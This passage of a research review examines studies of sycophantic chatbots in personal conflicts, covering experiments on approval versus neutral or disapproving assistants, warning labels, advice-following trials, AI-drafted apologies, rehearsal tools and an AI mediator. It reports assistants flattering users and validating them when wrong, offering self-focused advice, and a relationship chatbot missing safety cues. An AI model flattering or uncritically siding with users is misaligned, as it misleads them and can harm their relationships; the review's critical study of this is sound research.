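But the difficulty is a better reason to study neutral replies than to leave them out. If neutral replies affected people just as approving ones do, that would suggest that disapproval explains most of the gap. The researchers could also have avoided the ambiguity by including people who described their conflict and answered the questions without getting any reply.

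Other researchers have since built a neutral assistant that users can tell apart from a flattering one. In one of the smaller experiments in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim and colleagues had 391 people discuss a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral version of GPT-4o. People rated the sycophantic version higher for making them feel validated and recognizing their strengths (*d* = 0.73) and for understanding and care (*d* = 0.54). The neutral version may still have seemed mildly approving, but much less so than the sycophantic one.

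### A comparison with a neutral assistant

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a preregistered experiment with 1,099 people that comes closer to the missing comparison. In a three-week study, they had found that people with a sycophantic assistant grew less satisfied with their social lives than people with a neutral one, and they wanted to know whether affirmation had turned users against the other people in their conflicts. After a single conversation about a conflict scenario, people who used the sycophantic assistant did not blame the other person more than those who used the neutral one, and they were no less likely to consider that person's perspective.

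This result is consistent with disapproval explaining much of the gap in the *Science* experiments. If the 1,099 people were split evenly between two assistants, the experiment would usually have detected a *d* of about 0.17 or more. In the live chat, participants' sense of being in the right differed by about 0.6, and an effect that large on blame would have been very hard to miss.

It is not a direct replication, because the outcomes were different. Cheng and colleagues asked people about their own conduct and what they should do about it, while this experiment measured people's views of the other person. Ruth could become convinced that the deadline left her no choice and that she owes no apology, without thinking any worse of Dan. She would then score higher on being in the right and lower on repair, but her blame of Dan would not change. She could also understand why Dan is hurt and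 still believe she did nothing wrong.

The result on perspective-taking is harder to reconcile with the explanation that Cheng and colleagues favor. They found that their approving assistant mentioned the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its replies, much less often than the disapproving one, and suggest that it focused users on themselves. If so, one might expect its users to take the other person's perspective less. However, an assistant told to find someone's conduct unacceptable will naturally bring up the person they hurt, so the difference in mentions may mainly reflect how much the disapproving assistant talked about other people, with the neutral one somewhere in between.

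The simplest way to settle this would be to repeat the live chat with approving, neutral and disapproving assistants, keeping the same repair statements.

### Published responses

In July 2026 *Science* published a letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, about the paper. Meng accepts that approving answers reduced people's willingness to make amends in the experiments, a conclusion that assumes the disapproving group is a fair baseline. But Meng objects to the paper's comparison between models and people, arguing that popular forum comments and expert advice may not resemble what people say to each other in real life. "Humans are also likely to behave sycophantically," Meng writes. Ruth's sister, for example, might side with her as readily as a chatbot would. The quotation is taken from *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), a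 blog post that quotes the exchange at length.

In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues agree that no single human baseline is perfect, because people use the same AI as an adviser, an outside opinion, an editor and an assistant. They defend using people with no stake in the conflict as the baseline, since users often regard AI as a neutral outsider, and leave open whether close friends would agree with the user more or less often. This seems a fair answer. The choice of baseline also does not affect the three experiments, which compared two groups of users with each other.

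Meng also warned that reducing sycophancy could make assistants seem less empathic and less useful. The researchers agreed that the effects of emotional validation need to be separated from those of perceived authority and, according to Simanaitis, said study 2a had ruled out a warm, friendly style as the explanation. But style is only part of emotional validation. Even the plainly worded approving reply included reassurance that the expectant father's wish to share the news was understandable. The experiment varied how friendly the replies sounded but didn't separate comforting someone from agreeing with them. An assistant could sympathize with Ruth over how much Dan's silence hurts while telling her that she let him down, and study 2a doesn't show what effect that sympathy would have.

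Alongside the original paper, *Science* published *In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary by the social psychologist Anat Perry. Perry writes in the abstract that sycophantic AI "distorts social judgments and behaviors". The paper's experiments support the claim about judgments, although they lacked a neutral arm, but their only evidence about behaviors is letters to fictional people.

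News coverage tended not to question the comparison. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* said the non-sycophantic models "gave it to them straight". That description is reasonable for the scenario replies, which followed the forum's verdict. It is less so for the live chat, where the researchers had instructed the assistant to disapprove before anyone had described what they had done.

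### Do warning labels help?

If approving answers do discourage people from apologizing, one cheap remedy might be to warn users about them. Some lawmakers have proposed labels for chatbots. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested three of them. They recruited 2,800 people, 2,610 of whom entered the analysis, and had them discuss a real conflict with the same approving assistant as in the live chat. One group saw no label. Each of the others saw a banner above the chat the whole time:

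- The basic label read "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The sycophancy label warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- The impact label repeated that warning and added that such behavior had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The basic label had no detectable effect on any outcome measured. The other two labels made people slightly more skeptical. The sycophancy label reduced trust in the chatbot's integrity (*d* = 0.18) and the desire to use it again (*d* = 0.15). Neither of these two labels made people feel less understood or cared for.

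None of the labels significantly changed repair intention, which the researchers measured with the same three statements. The effects were +0.03 for the basic label, +0.06 for the sycophancy label and −0.01 for the impact label. Participants' sense of being in the right fell by 0.05, 0.08 and 0.09 respectively, also not significantly.

A result that is not significant can still leave room for a useful effect, so Ibrahim and colleagues set a stricter test in advance. They would conclude that a label made no meaningful difference only if its confidence interval excluded any improvement of 0.15 or more. For repair intention, the basic label (upper limit 0.14) and the impact label (0.09) passed this test, but the sycophancy label (0.17) did not. For the sense of being in the right, the intervals for the two stronger labels reached improvements of 0.19 and 0.20, and the basic label's reached 0.15,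 right at the threshold. By this standard, the experiment clearly rules out a meaningful benefit in only two of the six comparisons, so the paper's statement that none of the labels reduced people's susceptibility is somewhat too strong.

These limits can be compared with the effects in the original live chat, although the two experiments had different participants. In the live chat, the gap in repair intention between approval and disapproval was a *d* of about 0.25. An improvement of 0.17 would close about two-thirds of that gap, and the best estimate for the sycophancy label, 0.06, would close about a quarter. For people's sense of being in the right, even an improvement of 0.20 would close only about a third of the gap.

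Every group in this experiment talked to the approving assistant, so the experiment can't show how much of the original gap came from that assistant's approval and how much from the other assistant's criticism. If most of the gap came from the criticism, the labels had little effect of approval to reduce. A warning that the chatbot may be flattering her might make Ruth trust the chatbot less, but she wouldn't learn from the warning that Dan was counting on her to read the poem.

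## Whether people act on the advice

A change in Ruth's willingness to apologize affects Dan only if it changes what she does. Over decades of research, mostly on health habits such as exercise and diet, psychologists have found that behavior usually changes less than intentions do. The best evidence on whether people act on chatbot advice comes from two trials that followed users for two to three weeks. Both relied on users' own accounts, and neither reports a verified apology or a reconciliation.

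### The intention-behavior gap

People often fail to do what they intend. *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1) Vaccine in Hong Kong* cites an estimate by the psychologist Paschal Sheeran that about 47% of people who intend to act don't. But this figure doesn't show how much behavior would change if advice changed people's intentions, because some people who intend to act would have acted anyway.

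Correlations have a similar problem, because people who intend to exercise often exercise already, so their intentions and later behavior partly reflect the same habits. *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) reports an average correlation of 0.42 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) between intentions and later behavior across 465 studies. In the studies that took past behavior into account, the correlation was 0.22. Sheeran and Webb (2016) warn in *The Intention-Behavior Gap* that changing even a good predictor of behavior may not change the behavior much.

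Experiments provide better evidence. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experimental tests in which a randomly assigned treatment significantly strengthened people's intentions and researchers then compared the groups' behavior. On average, the treatments changed intentions by a *d* of 0.66 and behavior by a *d* of 0.36, a little over half as much.

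Conner and Norman describe two later reviews of the same kind. Rhodes and Dickau looked at 11 experiments on physical activity and found a much weaker effect on behavior. McDermott and colleagues looked at 25 experiments on physical activity or healthy eating and found a slightly stronger one.

### Scaling the live-chat effect

These reviews allow a rough guess at how much behavior might have changed after the live chat in the *Science* paper. Cheng and colleagues found a gap of 0.49 points in repair intention between the approving and disapproving assistants, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.75 and 800 participants. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so

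standard error ≈ (0.75 − 0.22) / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.135.

If each group had 400 people, the standard error is the standard deviation multiplied by √(1/400 + 1/400), so

standard deviation ≈ 0.135 / 0.0707 ≈ 1.91

and

*d* ≈ 0.49 / 1.91 ≈ 0.26.

The last column of the table multiplies this 0.26 by the ratio of behavior change to intention change in each review.

| Review | Change in intention (*d*) | Change in behavior (*d*) | Ratio | Expected effect on repair behavior (*d*) |
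|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and Sheeran | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| Rhodes and Dickau | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| McDermott and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.17 |

Suppose 50 of every 100 people who talk to the disapproving assistant later apologize. If people's inclination to apologize follows a bell curve, and those above some cutoff apologize, a *d* of 0.14 means about 44 of every 100 would apologize after talking to the approving assistant. The other two ratios give 43 and 47. An experiment with 800 people would miss an effect of 0.14 about half the time.

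This estimate depends on several assumptions, most obviously that apologies work like exercise and diet. In some ways apologies should be easier to carry out. Webb and Sheeran found that changed intentions had more effect on behavior when people had more control over it and when habit played little part. Ruth can text Dan whenever she likes, and few people apologize out of habit.

Other features of an apology could weaken the link between intention and behavior. A National Cancer Institute guide lists four features of a behavior that affect how well intentions predict it. One is social involvement, and an apology always involves someone else. Ruth may also have conflicting goals, such as getting her friend back and not giving in first. In a review of physical activity that Conner and Norman cite, goal conflict significantly affected the link in six of nine tests.

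The estimate also assumes that the change in intention lasts. Conner and Norman cite a 2007 study in which intentions correlated with behavior at 0.60 among people whose intentions were stable over time and at 0.27 among people whose intentions were less stable. The live-chat participants answered right after the conversation, so their answers don't show whether the change lasted. If Ruth's sister brings up the poem the next morning, the chatbot may no longer influence what Ruth does.

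The repair scale also measured whether people felt obligated to act more than whether they planned to, so the true ratio could be lower than in the reviews.

Finally, the calculation assumes that behavior changes in proportion to intention. Webb and Sheeran also examined 15 studies that had barely changed intentions (*d* = 0.07), yet behavior still changed by 0.20. The treatments evidently worked in other ways too, perhaps by making people more confident that they could carry out the behavior. The main group had 0.59 more change in intention than these 15 studies but only 0.16 more change in behavior. This ratio of 0.27 would reduce the expected effect of the live chat to about 0.07. However, the review selected its main group for significant changes in intention, which tends to exaggerate those changes and make the ratio too low.

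An effect of around 0.1 therefore seems a reasonable guess, though the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Approval might account for only part of the effect, since the live chat study had no neutral arm.

### A trial that checked back after two to three weeks

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked people whether they had acted on a chatbot's advice. Most of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. In July 2025 they recruited a broadly representative sample of UK adults and included 2,302 of them in the analysis.

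Participants chose health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about that part of their lives. One of the relationship questions was "Have you done things to hurt others that you might regret?" The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Eight of the groups discussed a personal issue, and they covered every combination of three choices:

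- Safety: the assistant had either brief safety instructions or detailed ones based on professional practice.
- Actionability: it gave either general advice or specific steps.
- Personalization: it either did or did not have the user's demographic details and questionnaire answers.

The ninth group, the control, talked about a hobby or interest.

A separate model checked every answer for harmful advice, and GPT-4o replaced any that were flagged. The researchers reviewed the flagged answers and judged 0.09% of all the assistant's messages potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one of these messages. The filter checked for departures from professional best practice and for possible psychological or physical harm, so it might not have caught an answer that simply took the user's side in a quarrel.

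Two to three weeks later, 2,190 people (95%) completed the follow-up, an unusually high share for a study of this kind. The researchers had offered higher hourly pay for the second session. Dropout did not differ noticeably between groups, so it is unlikely to explain the results.

### Following advice about hobbies

Among people who had discussed a personal issue, 75.6% said they had followed the assistant's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had discussed a hobby. The difference is about 16 percentage points (95% interval 10 to 22).

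People in the hobby group received some advice they could follow. The researchers had not told the assistant to give them any, but it made about 0.4 suggestions per exchange. For example, someone who mentioned board games might get a list of others to try.

Six in ten people said they followed suggestions from a chat about their hobbies, so a large part of the 75.6% headline figure may reflect how readily people try easy suggestions, or say they did. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have misremembered or given the answer that made them look good. A conversation could also contain many suggestions, and someone who had tried only one could reasonably answer yes.

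The two groups received different advice, so the 16-point difference between them doesn't show that the chatbot changed the behavior of 16% of its users. Trying a new board game, for example, is easier than calling an estranged brother. The difference could arise because people take advice about personal problems more seriously, or because the assistant made suggestions more often in those conversations.

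Neither figure shows what people would have done without advice. If Ruth had already decided to text Dan, and the chatbot then suggested texting him, she would count as having followed its advice. To find out how many people acted because of the advice, the researchers would have needed to ask both groups about the same action, such as contacting someone they had fallen out with.

### Relationship advice, personal details and flattery

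Of the people who discussed health, 73.0% said they had followed the advice, compared with 70.5% for relationships and 64.8% for careers. Only the difference between health and careers was statistically significant. The paper doesn't explain why all three rates are lower than the overall 75.6%, so the relationship figure is best read as "about seven in ten".

The trial also included much more than quarrels. The relationship questions covered loneliness, grief, sex and difficulty making friends, as well as hurting others and feeling betrayed. Quarrels with colleagues came under careers. The trial doesn't show how many people discussed a conflict in which they were at fault, how often the assistant suggested that they apologize, or how many did.

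Of the three choices, only personalization clearly affected whether people followed the advice. The rate rose from 73.6% without personal details to 77.7% with them, with a 95% interval for the increase of 0.2 to 8 percentage points. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that the details made the advice more practical for the user's situation. They also point out that commercial chatbots may remember hundreds of conversations, so the effect could be larger in ordinary use. But a chatbot could use details of Ruth's deadlines to give her more suitable advice and still have no information about Dan's morning.

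The trial gives some support for using intentions as an early sign of behavior. Right after the conversation, participants rated how strongly they intended to follow the advice. Each additional point on that rating was associated with nearly double the odds of later saying they had followed it (e^0.66 ≈ 1.9). But both measures are self-reported, and participants who like to seem cooperative might give high answers both times.

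Luettgau and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade how sycophantic the assistant had been. The overall grade was not clearly related to whether people followed the advice. When the researchers looked at the parts of the grade separately, people whose assistant flattered them more, or seemed to seek their approval more, were more likely to say they had followed its advice. This is only weak evidence that flattery leads people to follow advice, because the researchers ran this analysis after seeing the data, and some users may both draw out flattery and be inclined to follow advice.

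They also concluded that people did not rely less on the chatbot when more was at stake. More than 60% said they had followed advice even when it was high-stakes. GPT-4o graded the stakes here too, and its instructions gave messages as an example of something "easily reversible". A message about a dentist's appointment may be easy to reverse, but Ruth couldn't take back an angry text to Dan. The result is therefore little evidence of whether people are careful with advice that could end a friendship.

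### Effects on well-being

The advice did not improve people's well-being more than a chat about hobbies did. Luettgau and colleagues combined several questionnaires on mood, health and social life into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal issue scored slightly lower than the hobby group, by 0.09 points (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15). By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02 points, indistinguishable from zero.

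Personalized advice led to slightly higher well-being at follow-up than advice without personal details, but not higher than a chat about hobbies. A similar share of each group, about 6–8%, developed clinically significant symptoms of depression or anxiety or got noticeably worse.

People who said they had followed the advice improved more than those who had not. The same was true in the hobby group, where the difference was if anything larger, so this doesn't show that the advice worked. People who feel ready to change something may both act on suggestions and feel better later, whatever a chatbot tells them.

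The trial had no group that skipped the conversation, so it can't show whether talking to the chatbot was better than not talking to it. Well-being is also an awkward measure of advice about a quarrel. Admitting to Dan that she let him down could make Ruth feel worse for a week, especially if he doesn't reply, and still be the right thing to do. Nobody measured how the other people in these relationships felt.

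### Three weeks with a flattering assistant

Unlike Luettgau and colleagues, Ibrahim and colleagues varied how much the assistant agreed with its users, in a series of experiments that began by examining what people want from an adviser.

In the first experiment, 228 people described a situation they wanted advice about and rated how much different kinds of support would matter to them, either from someone close or from an AI. Understanding and care mattered much more to them when they came from a person (*d* = 0.77), and validation also mattered more (*d* = 0.64). Practical advice mattered about equally from both. The second experiment found that a sycophantic assistant was better than a neutral one at providing the kinds of support people had wanted more from a person, but its practical advice was rated no higher.

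In a third experiment, 592 people talked to one of the two assistants, then thought about discussing the same situation with a friend, partner or relative they would normally turn to. Those who had used the sycophantic assistant expected to need more effort to make that person understand them (*d* = 0.18), and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough (*d* = 0.26). Both effects are small, and the researchers didn't check whether anyone skipped the conversation. If Ruth skipped hers, she might not get advice from the one person who knew about the poem.

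The fourth experiment lasted three weeks and included 1,364 US adults. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned them to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations, on topics they picked from a list of 16. The researchers designed the topics around questionable choices, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, because an assistant that agreed with these choices could do harm.

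People who used the sycophantic assistant were less satisfied with their social interactions than people who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, *d* = 0.20). They did not spend noticeably less time with others (*d* = −0.03). Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the assistant changed how people felt about their social lives but not how they behaved.

That describes the two results fairly, but time spent with others is a crude measure of behavior. Ruth could see her friends just as often and never call Dan. The study had only about 340 people in each group, so it could also easily have missed an effect of the size estimated above for repair.

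The drop in satisfaction also calls for caution. Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered satisfaction as an exploratory measure, not a main outcome. People without an assistant did not fill in the weekly surveys that measured it, so the sycophantic assistant may have lowered satisfaction or the neutral one may have raised it.

One of the main outcomes was intellectual humility, roughly the readiness to accept that one's views may be wrong. After three weeks, it was practically the same with the sycophantic and neutral assistants (*d* = 0.01). This is compatible with the *Science* experiments, in which participants answered questions about one particular conflict. Repeated flattery may affect how people judge the quarrel they are discussing without making them more stubborn in general.

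### Following advice and repairing a relationship

In the three-week study, the sycophantic assistant's suggestions were less prosocial and more self-focused than those of the other assistants, according to an analysis in the supplement. It might, for example, be more likely to tell Ruth to protect her time than to call Dan. Its users nevertheless reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than users of the neutral or challenging assistants did. The weekly surveys also asked about actions people had taken on the advice, but the main article reports only the intentions.

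If people acted on those intentions, flattery could reduce repair in two ways. It could leave them feeling that they owe nothing, as in the *Science* experiments, and make them more willing to follow advice that rarely mentions the other person. The earlier estimate of a *d* around 0.1 doesn't include the second effect, because the live-chat assistants gave little practical advice.

The share of people who follow advice is a poor measure of its quality. Suppose two assistants each advise 100 people who owe someone an apology. The first suggests apologizing to 60 of them, and half of those 60 do, so 30 people apologize. The second suggests it to only 30, and two-thirds of them do, so 20 people apologize. A larger share of people follow the second assistant's advice, but fewer apologize.

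Luettgau and colleagues' follow-up question was whether people had followed the advice, whatever it was, so it could not have been used to distinguish between these assistants. If a chatbot told Ruth to give Dan some space, she could stay silent for three weeks and truthfully answer yes.

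## Chatbots that draft messages, coach users or mediate disputes

Besides giving Ruth its opinion, a chatbot could write her apology, play Dan so she can practice talking to him, or join a chat with both of them and help them reach an agreement. Researchers have tested all three uses, but in most of the tests the other party was an imaginary person, a researcher or another AI.

### Apologies written with AI

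When Ruth apologizes to Dan, he reacts both to her words and to what he learns about her from them. A chatbot may write a better apology than she would, but Dan then learns less about her from it. Researchers can separate the two effects by showing people the same text with and without a note that AI helped write it.

*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) asked 280 people to imagine planning a neighborhood event with a friend called John. In one version, the event went badly and John texted to apologize for his part in it. In others, he thanked the participant, blamed them or boasted. Half the participants saw a label under the text saying "parts of this message were written with the help of AI". Everyone then rated John from 1 to 7 on eight traits, such as kind and trustworthy, and the average was his warmth score.

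| John's message | Warmth without a label | Warmth with the AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |

When John apologized, the label made him seem 1.08 points less warm, a very large effect (*d* of about 1.3). ChatGPT had written all the messages, labeled or not, so its apology was good enough to make John seem warm, and the drop came entirely from what readers inferred from the label. The small differences for blaming and boasting were not significant.

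Khadpe and colleagues think this happens because the label makes a message weaker evidence of what the sender is like, whether the message is kind or unkind. In an earlier study, they had asked 119 people to rate, from 1 to 9, how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to communicate as John did. Dividing the "warm" rating by the sum of the two ratings gives a score, where 0.5 means the message reveals nothing about the sender's warmth. The apology averaged 0.75 without the label and 0.50 with it. The blaming message's score rose from 0.39 to 0.50 with the label, although that change could be due to chance.

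Few participants concluded that John was a bad person. When the researchers asked why he had used AI, about half of the reasons people gave were that he needed help finding the words, and only 9 of 145 reflected badly on his character. Participants also found him warmer when he sent a labeled apology than when he blamed them. But the study had no group in which John sent nothing, which is what someone who can't face writing the message alone might otherwise do.

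Glikson and Asscher (2023), in *AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context*, measured willingness to forgive, which is different from warmth, in three scenario studies about a conflict at work. Using AI tools made an apology seem less authentic and participants less willing to forgive, and it didn't help if the sender admitted using them. The apology seemed no less authentic when the sender used only one of the three available tools.

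It probably matters what the AI contributes. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* summarizes six studies led by Scott Claessens, with nearly 4,000 UK participants. People judged AI users especially harshly when the task was a love letter, an apology or wedding vows. Claessens also tested senders who used AI only for ideas and feedback and were open about it. According to a University of Guelph article, people still considered them less moral, warm and authentic than senders who wrote without AI. This fits Glikson and Asscher's result if readers mind help with what to say more than help with how to say it. Ruth's apology is still hers if AI corrects her grammar, but it may not be if AI suggests what she should be sorry for.

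Claessens said in ABC News' *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (2026) that people want others to put effort into a relationship because effort shows they are invested in it. He agreed that AI could be justified in some cases, such as when a couple doesn't share a native language.

### When the recipient doesn't know

Dan may never find out how Ruth wrote her message. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, showed 647 Americans an email from someone called Alex. The email was a thank-you note from a close friend, one of two job applications or feedback from a colleague, depending on the scenario. ChatGPT had again written every message. The researchers told one group that Alex had written the email alone and another that AI had generated all of it. They told a third group that it could be either, and told the fourth nothing about how it was written.

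People thought much worse of Alex if they knew AI had written the email than if they believed Alex had (*d* = 1.69). But those who were told nothing about who wrote it judged Alex about as favorably as those who believed Alex wrote it (*d* = 0.07).

Being told that it could be either made people only slightly more critical. Zhu and Molnar assume that an uncertain reader's impression is a weighted average of the two certain ones:

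impression when unsure = (1 − *p*) × impression if human + *p* × impression if AI,

where *p* is how likely the reader thinks it is that AI wrote the message. On their standardized scale, the three impressions were 0.13, 0.39 and −0.94, so

*p* = (0.39 − 0.13) / (0.39 + 0.94) ≈ 0.20.

Readers therefore reacted as if there were about a one-in-five chance that AI had written it. Zhu and Molnar consider this naive, because 46% of the same participants had used AI to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks. But the share of messages written with AI is presumably much lower than the share of people who had used it at least once, so one in five may not be a bad guess.

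None of these emails was an apology. In an article on the University of Michigan's website, Molnar describes two experiments with more than 1,300 participants that included an emailed apology. Participants again penalized known AI use, and most did not consider that a personal message might come from AI. According to PsyPost's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages*, the researchers ran the second experiment seven months after the first to check whether people had grown more suspicious as they became used to these tools.

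This offers Ruth little reassurance, because the participants had never seen anything else that Alex or John had written, while Dan has years of Ruth's texts to compare with. If she still hasn't told the chatbot about the poem, its draft won't mention it, and Dan may mind that more than the style. These studies measured how the sender came across, not whether the apology covered the right offense. The participants were also only imagining the situation, so nobody had actually hurt them.

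In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) had 219 pairs of strangers discuss a policy issue in a chat app. They randomly decided which of them could use "smart replies", short suggested responses that the user can send with a tap. About 14% of all messages were smart replies.

People felt closer to partners who used more smart replies and rated them as more cooperative. But people who suspected their partner of using smart replies felt less close to them and rated them as less cooperative. Suspicion was only weakly correlated with actual use (r = 0.22). The evidence for the benefit of actual use is stronger because it comes from the random assignment. Disliking a partner may partly have caused the suspicion, since people may assume that someone who seems cold is letting a machine answer.

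Hohenstein and colleagues attribute the benefit to changes in language, since smart replies tend to be positive. In a second experiment, with 291 pairs, they varied the tone of the suggestions. Negative suggestions made the conversations more negative than positive suggestions did (*d* = 0.35). A chatbot that has accepted Ruth's complaint about the silent treatment could likewise make her message to Dan more resentful. Some Claude users have regretted sending messages that Claude drafted.

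An AI draft can therefore help if the recipient doesn't suspect AI was used, but it can do considerable damage if they find out. Hiding the use of AI may also trouble the sender. Danielle Hass, who studies consumer behavior at Kennesaw State University, told ABC News that people in her scenario experiments felt guilty about AI-written personal messages, mainly because using them seemed dishonest. The same article describes an art project in which passersby confessed their uses of AI. One wrote that they had used it to win an argument and were "not proud" of it.

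### Practicing with a simulated opponent

A chatbot could instead help Ruth prepare for a conversation she will have in her own words. *Rehearsal* (Shaikh, Chai and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for this, built using OpenAI's GPT-4 and a theory of conflict that distinguishes three main ways of arguing. Ruth could appeal to interests ("I know how much the day mattered to you"), to rights ("Friends answer each other's texts") or to power ("Answer me, or I'll tell everyone how you're behaving"). According to the theory, Ruth should rely on interests, because appeals to rights or power tend to provoke more of the same.

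The user types a message to a simulated opponent, such as an angry customer. The system works out which strategy the opponent should use next, estimates how close the two are to a resolution, and writes the opponent's reply. It also shows the user messages they could have sent using other strategies, and lets them see how the conversation would have gone.

The planning steps were necessary because GPT-4 alone gave in too quickly, sometimes offering solutions when the user had not tried to resolve anything. Someone who practiced against it might learn that threats work.

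Shaikh and colleagues tested the system with 40 people. All watched a four-minute video about the strategies and received a written summary. Half also practiced three scenarios with the system, and the whole training could take up to 25 minutes. Everyone then took a quiz and had a new conflict over chat with one of the researchers, who did not know which participants had practiced. The participants knew they were talking to a real person and were told to resolve the conflict. Each side sent ten messages.

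| Average number of messages per chat | Practiced | Video and summary only |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals to interests | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Concrete proposals | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Threats or coercion | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Appeals to rules or norms | about 0 | 0.5 |

All four differences were statistically significant. The difference in threats had a *d* of about 0.7, but with only 20 people in each group, the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.4. The researcher was supposed to retaliate against threats and appeals to rules, so one early threat could lead to several more. The counts may therefore exaggerate how differently the two groups approached the conflict.

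People who practiced also had more training than the others, who went straight from the video and summary to the quiz. The study can't show whether practicing with a simulated opponent works better than role-playing with a friend for the same amount of time. It also can't show whether the skills last, because the test came immediately after the training.

Participants completed a questionnaire about how they handle conflict before the training and again after the final chat. Compared with the other group, those who had practiced reported becoming more inclined to force their own way and less inclined to yield, even though they had made fewer threats. Shaikh and colleagues suspect that these participants had become better at noticing when they were being forceful. If so, a trial that relied on self-reports could have concluded that effective training had made people worse at handling conflict.

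### A relationship chatbot and a writing exercise

*The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that relied on self-reports but followed people's actual relationships for two weeks. In July 2024 the researchers recruited people, mostly in the UK, who were in a relationship and had a specific problem they wanted to work on. They screened out anyone who reported violence, threats or frequent emotional abuse from a partner, or recent suicidal thoughts. The analysis included 258 people.

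Half of them discussed their problem with Amanda, a version of GPT-4o instructed to act as a relationship therapist. It was also instructed to show empathy, ask one question at a time and offer no advice until after at least ten exchanges. The other half did a writing exercise of similar length, which an earlier study had found to help couples. They described a recent disagreement, then wrote about how a neutral person who wanted the best for everyone might see it. They also wrote about what might stop them from taking this view in the next two weeks and how they could take it anyway.

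Both groups improved on 13 of 14 measures by almost the same amount. For example, participants' average rating of how well they communicated with their partner about the problem rose over two weeks from 4.63 to 5.30 in the Amanda group and from 4.62 to 5.33 in the writing group. Right after the session, people who had talked to Amanda were less likely to describe themselves as withdrawing while their partner pressed for a discussion, but this difference was no longer significant at follow-up.

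The trial's most reliable finding is that a chatbot session had no clear advantage over writing alone for about 20 minutes. Vowels and colleagues conclude that both methods were effective, but the trial had no group that did neither, so it cannot show whether either one helped. People tend to enter a study like this when a problem is bothering them, and many such problems ease within two weeks anyway. The analysis also left out people who did not complete their session, which could make either method look better than it would in ordinary use.

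People still liked Amanda, rating it on average 4.19 out of 5 for usability and 3.99 for its skills as a therapist. Those ratings don't show whether it helped more than a blank page would have. Amanda also failed to ask about the user's safety after two of the three remarks that the researchers thought called for it, including one from a participant who felt like "just giving up".

The trial provides little information about repair. At follow-up, the researchers asked whether people had put what they learned into practice with their partner, but the paper does not report the answers. The partners took no part, so if Ruth said that she and Dan were communicating better, the researchers could not check whether he agreed.

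A smaller study, *Evaluating the Efficacy of Amanda*, tested a voice version of the chatbot with 54 people and also reported improvements. Its summary mentions no comparison group, so the study adds little to the evidence that Amanda caused the improvements.

### An AI mediator

A mediator hears from both sides, so Dan could bring up the poem himself. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) tested whether an AI could mediate an invented dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer believes the seller sent the wrong jersey and wants a refund. The seller says the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other.

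All 164 participants played the seller. GPT-4o played the buyer, partly to make sure that the dispute was heated enough to need a mediator. Participants learned only afterwards that the buyer was GPT-4o. Each side gave different weight to the refund, the two reviews and receiving an apology. Participants could earn up to $3 extra by getting what they had said they wanted, but they earned nothing extra if either side walked away.

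The researchers randomly assigned participants to an AI mediator, a human mediator or no mediator. The AI mediator used two versions of GPT-5. One decided after each message whether to step in, and the other wrote what to say. The human mediators were online workers without professional training. Both kinds of mediator could see how much each side cared about each issue, information that real disputants may not reveal.

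| Mediator | Disputes | Ended with someone walking away |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 54.2% |
| Human novice | 50 | 58.0% |

These differences could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval for the difference between the AI mediator and no mediator runs from about 25 percentage points fewer walkaways to 11 points more. The experiment was too small to show whether the AI helped people reach an agreement.

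The AI mediator did make the sellers calmer. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored the emotions in each seller's messages on a scale from 0 to 1. Negative emotion fell from an average of 0.24 just before the AI mediator's messages to 0.18 just after them, but did not fall significantly after the human mediators' messages. To check whether sellers would have calmed down anyway, Hale and Gratch had the AI mark where it would have stepped in during disputes that had no mediator, and found no significant fall at those points. The scores are rough, since they agreed moderately with people's judgments of anger (a correlation of 0.58) but not at all with their judgments of fear (0.03).

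The AI mediator also proposed trade-offs at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. When the two sides wanted different things, and so had more to gain from a trade, the AI seemed to help them get more of what they wanted in total, but this result fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.056).

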